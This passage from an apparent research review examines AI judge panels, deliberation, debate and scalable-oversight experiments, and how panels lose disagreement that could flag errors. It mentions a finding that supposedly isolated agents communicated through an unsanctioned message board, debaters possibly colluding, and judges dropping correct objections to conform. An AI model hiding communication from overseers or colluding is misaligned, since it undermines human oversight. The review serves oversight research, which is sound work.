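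If everyone had heard everyone, one round would have taken them all to 0.6. Zollman reports in his survey that, when people start out equally reliable, the networks that work best in this model are those in which everyone has the same number of connections. Two experiments confirmed that group estimates drift towards the first guesses of well-connected people. A panel can avoid this drift by collecting verdicts blind and averaging them once, so that each opinion is counted only once.

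### Combining and searching

In the last two models, the group's members already hold the evidence between them and have to combine it. Zollman's survey separates such problems from search, in which people have to gather evidence and their current beliefs affect what they learn next. The averaging theorem from earlier in this report is about combining evidence, whereas lock-in is a problem of search.

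The three researchers' results show that averaging can improve a group's estimate and still lead it to the wrong choice. Working apart, they estimated the new treatment's success rate at 0.36, 0.43 and 0.57, when the true rate was 0.55. Their squared errors average about 0.017. The mean of their estimates, 0.45, has a smaller squared error of about 0.010, as the theorem guarantees. But 0.45 is below 0.5, so a group that acts on the average abandons the better treatment.

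The average is a fine summary of the evidence so far, but using it to decide whether anyone should gather more is a mistake. The group could report 0.45 and still have one researcher keep treating patients with the new method.

Restricting communication can sometimes help a group combine evidence too, for a different reason. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents who each began with one piece of evidence and traded it in pairs. All of them reasoned perfectly and shared their best evidence. When agents met at random, unlimited sharing brought them closest to the truth. When they mostly met others who already agreed with them, unlimited sharing split them into two confident camps, and those who had started out wrong mainly collected more misleading evidence. The problem was that evidence reached the wrong agents, and no search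 was involved. A panel whose operator collects every verdict doesn't have this problem.

### The conditions for lock-in

Lock-in in Zollman's models requires the first three of these conditions, and the last two make it more likely:

1. The group is still gathering evidence, and its current belief determines which evidence it gathers. A panel that marks a fixed pile of finished essays doesn't meet this condition, because its verdict on one essay has no effect on what it reads next.
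2. Pursuing the favoured option reveals little about the rejected one. If an operator runs every proposed bug fix through the same tests, including the fixes that the judges disliked, the rejected ones still produce evidence.
3. Nobody tests an option that currently looks worse, and no evidence about it arrives from outside, such as from users or random audits.
4. One unlucky run of results can change everyone's behaviour at once, because news spreads widely and nobody is stubborn. Judges who never communicate can still meet this condition, if a single average of their verdicts decides what everyone does next.
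5. Early evidence can easily mislead, because the options are close, each round brings little data, or the group has few independent members.

A panel that decides which of three research ideas an AI agent will pursue meets the first two conditions, because the ideas it turns down never produce results. A panel that screens code changes faces this problem mainly with the changes it rejects. Nobody runs those, so the mistake of rejecting a good change stays hidden, while a bad change it accepts may later cause a visible bug. A panel whose verdicts train a model also meets the first condition, since training changes the outputs the judges see next. If judges talk one another into a wrong answer about a finished piece of work, the error is lock-in only if their agreement stops somebody from looking further.

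### Ways to avoid stopping too early

The most direct remedy is to keep testing options that look worse. In a later model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers did this at random with a fixed probability. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it, the ring did better than the complete network if researchers explored 5% of the time, but worse if they explored 35% of the time. Once enough researchers explore, a few unlucky results no longer stop the community from testing the better option, and sharing results mostly helps.

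However, individual researchers have little reason to explore, since whoever tries a worse-looking option bears the cost while everyone benefits from the result. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) models people who take the future into account and finds that they still experiment less when they can learn from others. The total information in the community therefore falls as connections increase. Members are best off at an intermediate density of connections, where they make enough discoveries and still hear about them. But the operator of an AI panel pays for all the tests and gets all the benefit, so it can assign some tests to options that the panel ranked lower.

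When people always copy the best solution they know of, they quickly converge on one solution and may miss a better one. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups could do better when members instead adopted a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own.

Other remedies delay agreement without preventing it. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reports that networks that gradually add links can beat any fixed network, because people explore independently first and pool their findings later. Jonard and colleagues recommend dividing a large community into tightly connected groups with a few links between them. Each group settles quickly, perhaps on the wrong option, but groups that chose differently can then correct it. An operator could similarly have two or three small panels direct separate lines of testing before comparing results. In a model of AI systems that aggregate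 people's beliefs, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an aggregator that updates too quickly cannot reliably improve learning across different environments, while a slower one can.

It may also help to distinguish between the different things people share. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents that hold two rival theories of burning at once. The older theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, so they should lose mass. The newer one held that they take up oxygen and gain mass. In the simulated world, burning things gained mass. Half of the agents could observe this gain, while the other half could observe only that gas was absorbed, which both theories predicted.

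When the agents shared what each theory predicted but not which theory they favoured, the two halves kept favouring different theories. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves came to favour oxygen. Agents can therefore exchange a good deal of information and still disagree. But here, keeping their preferences private left half of them favouring the wrong theory, even though the other half had the evidence to correct them.

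All these methods use extra resources. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways of avoiding premature agreement: changing the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of starting beliefs, the way members learn, and the number of weak ties between groups. They found that gains in accuracy often required a lot more resources. An AI panel would spend them mainly on running tests that will usually confirm the first verdict. Such tests are easy to justify when each one takes a few seconds of computing, but much harder when each one requires a week of an agent's work or a trial on patients.

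## What happens when AI judges see one another's verdicts?

An operator can run fewer extra tests by limiting them to verdicts that look doubtful, and a close vote is one sign of doubt. Deliberation can remove that sign, because judges that deliberate usually end up agreeing, whether or not they have learned anything.

### From a split panel to a unanimous one

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) followed a panel through deliberation round by round. Seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, judged whether 600 short programs were correct. Other models had written the programs to solve standard coding exercises. Shu checked every program with a full set of tests, whose results the judges never saw.

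The judges gave their first verdicts in a blind round. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. Shu hid the peers' names and shuffled their order so that no judge could defer to a particular model. Shu also permanently dropped every program that received a reply with no readable verdict, which left 291 programs with seven verdicts in every round.

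| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

About 93% of the rise in unanimity came in the first round of deliberation. That increase took only about 240 changes among 2,037 verdicts, because most split votes had just one or two dissenters.

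Deliberation raised the majority's accuracy by less than a percentage point. It corrected two wrong results and introduced no new errors. The average judge must have improved by more than that, since most dissenters were wrong and joined a majority that was right. But the blind vote had already overruled those dissenters, so their switching didn't change the panel's results.

In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and 16 of those had a split vote. After three rounds it was wrong on 22, and all 22 votes were unanimous. An operator who tests only programs with split votes would have caught 16 errors before deliberation and none after it. The remaining errors are locked in because such an operator never runs the test that could correct a unanimous verdict.

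The lost warning was weaker than it seems, though. Split votes made up 60% of the blind votes, so finding two-thirds of the errors among them is barely better than chance. The majority was wrong on 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones. A 4–3 split was a better warning. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 votes that split this way and 85.5% of the rest.

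Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel. Shu ran each program on a fifth of the tests and used the pass or fail result to replace one judge's vote, trying this for every judge in turn. Replacing one vote can change the result only when the panel is split 4–3. On the blind votes, it changed the result in 8 of 2,037 cases, each time for the better. After deliberation, it never changed the result. The eight cases came from only two programs, so the experiment is better evidence of how the correction works than of how much it helps. For code, an operator can more simply let a failed test overrule the whole panel, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong however many judges approve it.

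### A second look with no peers

To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first round of deliberation under three other conditions. In one, each judge saw nothing from its peers and had to look carefully at the program again. In another, it saw its peers' real verdicts without their reasons. In the last, it saw random verdicts with stock reasons that could apply to any program. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

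| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous votes | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% | 80% |
| Peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 92% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

A second look alone produced about 80% of the rise. Conformity can't explain that part, because the judges had nobody to conform to.

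Why separate judges moved towards one another is unclear. Dissenters may usually have been wrong, so a judge that caught its own mistake joined the majority without knowing it. Or rethinking may bring out biases the models share. Kohli's finding that step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of effective votes is weak evidence for this second explanation.

When judges took a second look, seeing one another's real verdicts raised unanimity by 6 points, and seeing the reasons as well raised it by another 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even the last increase may not be due to persuasion, because including reasons also made the prompts longer. But 400 characters may be too few for a good argument to have its full effect.

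Judges certainly conformed in some cases. One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

Shu takes the judges' responses to random verdicts as further evidence of conformity, because 89.5% of the verdicts that changed moved towards the random majority shown. But each random verdict read "correct" with probability 0.82, so when the six weren't tied, the majority was "correct" about 99% of the time. Nearly all the judges who moved towards the majority therefore moved to "correct", and some might have done so without seeing any peers' verdicts, which makes the figure weaker evidence of conformity. A more informative result is that the panel ended up less unanimous with random verdicts than with none, which suggests that the judges did respond to them.

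The judges differed greatly in how easily they changed their verdicts. On a slightly larger set of programs, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing those of real peers, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The ranking was almost the same when the peer verdicts were random. An operator could therefore use random verdicts to screen for judges that change too readily, although seven models are too few to show how well this would work.

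### The hard programs that dropped out

The experiment's main weakness is that it lost most of the difficult programs. The judges split 4–3 in the blind vote on 98 programs, and 88 of those dropped out before the end. The blind majority was wrong on about 107 of the original 600 programs, and only 24 of those remained.

Shu rightly compares the same 291 programs throughout. Comparing all 600 blind votes with the 323 programs that survived the next round would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. But Shu's comparison doesn't show how deliberation affects hard programs. Deliberation might correct more mistakes on them, because there are more to correct, or it might turn more close calls into unanimous errors.

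One judge, Doubao, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first round of deliberation. With Doubao excluded, the other six judges followed the same pattern, and their rate of unanimous verdicts rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But this check covers only 298 programs, seven more than the main analysis, so it still leaves out almost all of the hard cases missing from that analysis.

Other checks are more reassuring. Two repeats of the first round gave 94.0% and 95.3% unanimity, and smaller panels drawn from the same judges converged just as fast. On 141 mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, but the number of unanimous mistakes also grew from one to seven. All of these tests used one form of deliberation with short replies, so judges that can argue at length could behave differently.

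### Why deliberation may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical reason why deliberation, which they call "debate", can produce so much agreement yet improve accuracy so little.

In one model, each judge keeps a tally of marks for each possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of all the judge's marks. After each round, the judge adds one mark to an answer for every verdict it saw in that round that chose that answer, including its own.

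Suppose five judges each start with 6 marks for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. Each then gives the right answer with probability 0.6. If four of the five give the right answer, every judge's tally becomes 10 to 5, and its belief in the right answer rises to 0.67. If only two do, the tally becomes 8 to 7, and the belief falls to 0.53. On average, three of the five give the right answer, which makes the tally 9 to 6 and leaves the belief at 0.6.

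The belief can move in either direction, but its expected value never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. This one resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of each colour shifts as the urn fills, but its expected value stays the same.

Choi and colleagues prove this for any judge whose belief equals the average belief of the judges it hears. When judges differ in strength, a weak judge gains by listening to stronger ones, who lose by listening to it. If all the tallies are the same size and every judge hears all the others, the expected value of the group's average belief still doesn't change.

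Deliberation can even make the vote slightly less accurate. In the example, each judge is right 60% of the time, and a majority of the five blind verdicts is right 68.3% of the time. After the judges deliberate for one round, a majority of their new verdicts is right 67.5% of the time. The judges are as accurate as before on average, but they have all heard the same five verdicts, so they now tend to be right or wrong together.

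In the experiments, five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, using the version of deliberation that did best for each model.

| Model | One copy | Majority vote, no deliberation | Vote after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

A larger Qwen model gave similar results on two of the benchmarks, where voting did as well as deliberation or better. Extra rounds of deliberation usually didn't help. On simple arithmetic, a vote among the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time, but only 67% after five rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers. A single copy scored 81%, so deliberation seems to have done harm there, which the theorem doesn't predict. On the one benchmark that involved judging, where the models guessed which of two replies people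 preferred, deliberation often did slightly better than voting. But the scores were all close to 50%, so neither method worked well.

The researchers also tried to steer the copies towards correct answers. When they froze every right answer as soon as a copy gave it, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This requires knowing the answers in advance, so they also tested two practical rules. One had each copy keep its answer if it matched the majority, and the other had each copy adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These rules reached 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% from voting without deliberation. They seem to work by keeping the group closer to its original vote.

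### When a reason outweighs a vote

The tally model counts every verdict equally, however good the reason behind it. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* and prove that deliberation can beat a majority vote. Their judges consider how likely each reply would be under different explanations of the item.

Suppose three judges review a code change. Two approve it with general remarks, each twice as likely if the code works as if it is broken. The third points to a line that crashes when the input is empty, a remark twenty times as likely if the code is broken. A majority vote approves the change. But a judge that weighs the replies treats the two approvals as 4 to 1 evidence that the code works and the objection as 20 to 1 evidence that it is broken. If both possibilities started out equally likely, the odds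 are now 5 to 1 that the code is broken, and all three judges should reject it.

The proof assumes that at least one judge starts with a reply that fits the right explanation best. This assumption fails whenever the whole panel makes the same mistake, as all nine of Kohli's judges did on 51 items. The proof also assumes that the judges' replies are independent given the explanation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases can violate this second assumption.

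A correct reply must also be convincing enough to outweigh the mistaken ones. If it favours the right explanation by only 1.1 to 1, six mistaken replies that each favour the wrong one by 2 to 1 will easily outweigh it. A reply that points to a crash anyone can trace may be convincing enough, but one that points to a subtle fault in an essay may not be.

In the experiments, seven copies of a model judged items from six benchmarks, with at most ten rounds of deliberation. Across models and benchmarks, deliberation beat the majority vote in 15 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with deliberation on every benchmark, most clearly on LLMBar, where its accuracy in picking the better of two responses rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the differences were smaller than the standard errors, which were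 usually between 2 and 4 points. Stronger judges may be better at recognising a good argument, but results from one strong model are weak evidence for this.

Deliberation removed disagreement even where it helped. On JudgeBench, within two rounds, either all seven judges or none were right on most panels.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Deliberation neither helps nor hurts when similar models pool their answers, but it helps when an agent contributes a correct and informative reply. Shu's panel seems closer to the first case, since removing the reasons lowered unanimity by only 4.3 points.

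Yoa and colleagues have one model answer alone and consult another only when the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest that it is unsure. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this method, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for deliberation among three agents. The method used about 1,100 tokens per problem, while voting used 5,200 and deliberation used 11,800. The reduction in tokens is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. However, the method does not correct confident mistakes. In a test that combined two models, answers in the most confident group were still wrong 14.5% of the time.

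### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the martingale result and look for ways around it. Their first change is to sample ten answers from a model and start the debate with the five that differ most. This raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1-8B.

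Selecting the most varied answers makes a simple vote count less reliable. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the five most varied answers include all three wrong ones and only two right ones, so the right answer's share drops from 70% to 40%. The method therefore needs a later step that does better than counting votes.

For that step, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents to report their confidence accurately and to consider one another's. In the tally model, a confident answer then adds a larger mark. If right answers add 1.5 on average and wrong ones add 1, three right answers and two wrong ones change a tally of 6 to 4 into 10.5 to 6. The belief rises from 0.60 to 0.64, whereas equal marks would have left it unchanged. The expected belief now rises each round,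 as long as confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. If the agents are confidently wrong, the same rule moves the group further from the truth.

With both changes, deliberation beat a majority vote in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 35.2% and Qwen's from 33.5% to 36.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gains were only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Varying the starting answers alone did worse than the vote on MMLU with both models.

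It isn't clear how much stated confidence contributed to the gain. The researchers also trained agents to pick the best answer without giving confidence scores, and with varied starting answers this version of Llama scored 35.0% on the science questions. Most of the gain there may therefore have come from the training and the varied answers. The natural correlation between the variety of the starting answers and the gain from deliberating was also very weak, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama over 26,624 deliberations.

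### Dissent added on purpose

In Zollman's models of science, disagreement helps when it lasts for a while and then ends. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tried to produce this kind of temporary disagreement in groups of five copies of one model. Each group first discussed a false claim, for example that eating only lemons cures cancer, as though it were settled. After four turns, the system gave the group a correction, and Arman measured how often the group accepted it.

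In some runs, software tracked how similar the replies were and, when they became too alike, told every agent to find a flaw in the consensus on the next turn. In other runs, the agents either received the same instruction at random or kept contrasting roles throughout, such as a sceptic and a defender of the mainstream view. Each figure in the table comes from 310 discussions.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini accepted the correction | Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the correction |
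|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when replies became too alike | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Dissent at random turns | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Fixed contrasting roles | 35.8% | – |

Temporary dissent helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal. Random timing worked nearly as well as the similarity trigger, and the difference could be chance. Fixed roles made the group worse at accepting the correction, perhaps because the agents kept to their roles after the evidence had changed.

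Gemini did not improve after the instruction, although its replies became more varied. Arman classified 160 of the replies that followed a call for dissent. In 94% of Gemini's replies, the agent kept the false claim and gave a new explanation for it. One agent might say that the acid in lemons kills tumours, while another credits the vitamin C. GPT-4o-mini kept the claim in this way in 24% of its replies, and in 49% it admitted that the claim was wrong. A panel can therefore give five different arguments for the same verdict, so an operator who wants to measure disagreement should compare the verdicts rather than the wording.

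Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, including its own. The correction came from outside the group, so the experiment tests whether dissent helps a group accept evidence. A panel that has to find its own mistakes faces a harder task.

### Who hears whom among AI agents

Another way to preserve disagreement is to limit which verdicts each judge sees. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, this made little difference. After two rounds, Qwen averaged 73.8% when every copy saw all the others' answers and 73.3% when each saw only some of them. When one central agent combined everybody's answers in each round, the average was only 65.5%, below the score of a single copy.

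In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied network shape on a far larger scale. They simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using response probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o. The agents met in pairs, chose between two words and scored if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Neither word was correct, so the results show how populations agree but not whether they find the truth.

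For three of the four models, agreement generally came fastest in dense networks and took up to twelve times as long in the sparsest ones. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won regardless of the network.

Passaro and colleagues then planted agents that always used the losing word. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, planted agents in the best-connected positions overturned the consensus once they made up about 3% of the population. They needed 16% in random positions and 35% in the least-connected positions. These figures are medians over many cases and mean little for a panel of nine. But an operator who lets one judge summarise the discussion for all the others gives that judge a similarly powerful position, and its mistakes could spread in the same way.

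### Recording verdicts blind

An operator can let judges deliberate and still keep a record of their original disagreement by starting with a blind round and saving the verdicts, since nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. Shu's second-look condition shows that the operator has to save them before asking any judge to reconsider, even privately.

The verdicts saved before deliberation have uses that the later ones can't replace. Averaging them still brings the gain that comes from disagreement. An operator also needs them to measure how often the judges make the same mistakes when working apart, and from that to estimate the number of effective votes. They also give each judge a fair track record, because after deliberation a judge that copies a better one appears equally accurate and earns the same weight.

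If a vote moves from 4–3 to 7–0 after the judges see one another's verdicts, the operator should usually still treat it as close, unless a judge has given a reason that somebody can check, such as an input that crashes the program. The result of running that input is better evidence than the fact that three or four judges changed their minds after reading about it.

The operator must also check that the judges are isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

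Even when judges vote without seeing one another's verdicts, they can all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to record. All seven judges on Shu's panel did so on eight of the 24 programs that the panel initially got wrong.

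## Does adversarial debate keep disagreement alive where it matters?

Adversarial debate gives one AI system the job of arguing against an answer, so it can produce an objection even when every judge on a panel would make the same mistake. This helps only if a weaker judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues designed debate so that the judge would have very little to check. In one of their examples, Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test one number but has no time to test a hundred, so Alice has to say how many of the 26 lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of Alice's must be too high. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 ×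 13, and Bob wins. For primes up to a million, this takes about 20 splits.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. Each revealed three pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. But neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters who argue in words can make false claims.

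Many arguments also don't split as neatly as a count of primes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. The debater with the wrong answer builds a long, complicated argument, and the honest debater can't find a short rebuttal. The debaters still disagree, but the judge has no single step to check.

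### Assigned and discovered disagreement

When judges on a blind panel disagree, the split is evidence that the item may be difficult. If an operator assigns one debater to each side, even easy items get an opposing case. A debater told to argue that 91 is prime will produce an argument, and so will one told to argue that 97 isn't. Because the opposing case exists whether the claim is true or false, its existence isn't evidence for or against the claim. Only its content can be, for example if it includes a factor of 91 that the judge can check.

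In Irving and colleagues' proposal, each agent chooses its answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither is forced to lie. They assigned sides only in their experiments, and most later researchers have also assigned sides in theirs. When there are only two options, this guarantees that one agent argues for the right answer, but also that the other argues for the wrong one.

### Experiments with weaker judges

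Early successes came from debates in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models had read a long article, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges' accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when the adviser was stronger.

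*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because a judge that always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. Debate also helped on reading tasks when the judge couldn't see the article, though letting the judge read it helped more. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

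They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use it. When the model was the only adviser, the judge found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much more accurate when the model had chosen wrongly and slightly less accurate when it had chosen correctly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. On code and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. It didn't help in two pairings of models, where the judge did far less checking after receiving a critique. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so an operator could get most of the benefit from a single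 independent critique.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported tests with people and newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

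| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. People started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. After the debate, they did only modestly better than a coin toss, but a single adviser didn't help them at all. Most of the AI judges already knew the facts, so a debate mainly exposed them to a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

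The judge's confidence after a debate is a better guide to doubtful items than the existence of a dispute. Across two of the experiments with people, 61% of all final judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

### Experts that look for the truth together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have models work together to resolve disagreements instead of competing. Two expert models answer a multiple-choice question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says whose argument is stronger on each. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads their final positions and either confirms the agreement or rules on the point they still disagree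 about, which the researchers call the crux.

In one example, the experts had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 and choose the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7. They swapped answers after one turn and swapped back after two. After the third, both chose 3/7, which is correct because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o's sum, 3 × 7 + 3, uses only three of the four numbers. The first swap shows that these models sometimes gave up a correct answer for a bad reason.

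The researchers tested two pairs of experts on 620 questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which were written to be hard even for specialists. They kept only questions on which exactly one expert in the pair was right at first. GPT-4o-mini and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B served as judges. The table gives average accuracy across the judges and question sets.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
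|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and in 11 of 12 when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time. But debate was a weak baseline, since tossing a coin between the two experts' answers would have scored 50%. With the first pair, the judge did better when the experts never spoke to each other. An operator who knew which expert was stronger could have done slightly better overall by always taking its answer. Joint resolution's advantage also depended on a weak judge. With stronger judges, debate beat it by about 3 points.

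The judge hardly ever had a crux to rule on. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the experts still disagreed at the end in only 12 of 619 completed cases. They agreed in the other 607, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which expert conceded.

The experts often agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini's final answers were wrong in 229 of the 619 cases. Even if those errors included all 12 remaining disagreements and both overruled agreements, the experts must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 215 times. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. In each of these cases, one expert started with the right answer and abandoned it. The problem was worst for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where joint resolution was right only about 38% of the time, although Claude alone had been right on 64% of the same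 questions.

As with the deliberating panels, the operator should save the first answers, because they conflicted on every question, while the final answers conflicted on only 2%.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts follow instructions and reason honestly. They didn't train models with the method or let the judge take part in the discussion. Training could also encourage collusion. Irving and colleagues warned that if both debaters were rewarded for honesty, they might make false statements that are consistent with each other. A debater that gains from exposing its opponent's lies has less reason to collude.

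### When both experts start out wrong

The sample left out every question on which the experts made the same error from the start. On such questions, experts have no disagreement for joint resolution to settle.

Suppose two experts answer 1,000 two-option questions. Both are right on 720, both are wrong on 120, and they disagree on the other 160, with each expert right on half of those. Each expert alone is right 80% of the time. If the experts jointly resolve their disagreements and get 62% of them right, they add about 99 right answers to the 720, for a total of 819, or 82%. Resolving every disagreement correctly would bring the total to only 88%, because both experts would still be wrong on the same 120 questions.

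With an assigned debate on all 1,000 questions, the judge would also see the right answer on those 120, but it would see a case for the wrong answer on the 720 that both experts had got right. The total rises to 900 if the judge decides 90% of the debates correctly, but falls to 750, worse than either expert alone, if it decides only 75% correctly. Assigned debate is worthwhile here only if the judge is right in more than about 82% of debates.

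This calculation may overstate the benefit of debate, because on the 120 shared errors the debater assigned to the right answer would be arguing against the conclusion it had reached by itself, and might argue badly. If there were ten options instead of two, the operator might not assign a debater to the right answer.

### An adviser that is usually right

In practice, the judge will often know which answer the stronger model favours, and that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position. In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four hard questions about law, medicine or an invented language, with help from a model that had answered exactly three correctly. Participants' final answers were 71% accurate, whereas always accepting the model's answer would have given them 75%.

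Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When an adviser is right on 75 questions out of 100, a method that corrects 10 of its 25 mistakes (40%) brings no overall gain if it also leads the judge to reject 10 of the 75 right answers (13%).

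In the second experiment, 106 people spent up to about 20 minutes online checking each of the model's answers, but the extra research didn't solve the problem. They grew more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. Some also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the model, and did no better. Ten people who worked without any AI were just as accurate on average, at 73%.

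Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original gain may have come from people relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy gives little protection against a model that knows more than they do.

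Deferring to the model is another error that judges can share. If the model is usually right and every judge on a panel has that information, they may all side with it, and their unanimous vote will add little to the model's own verdict. An operator can reduce this risk by hiding from the judges which side of a debate the model favours.

### Several judges for one debate

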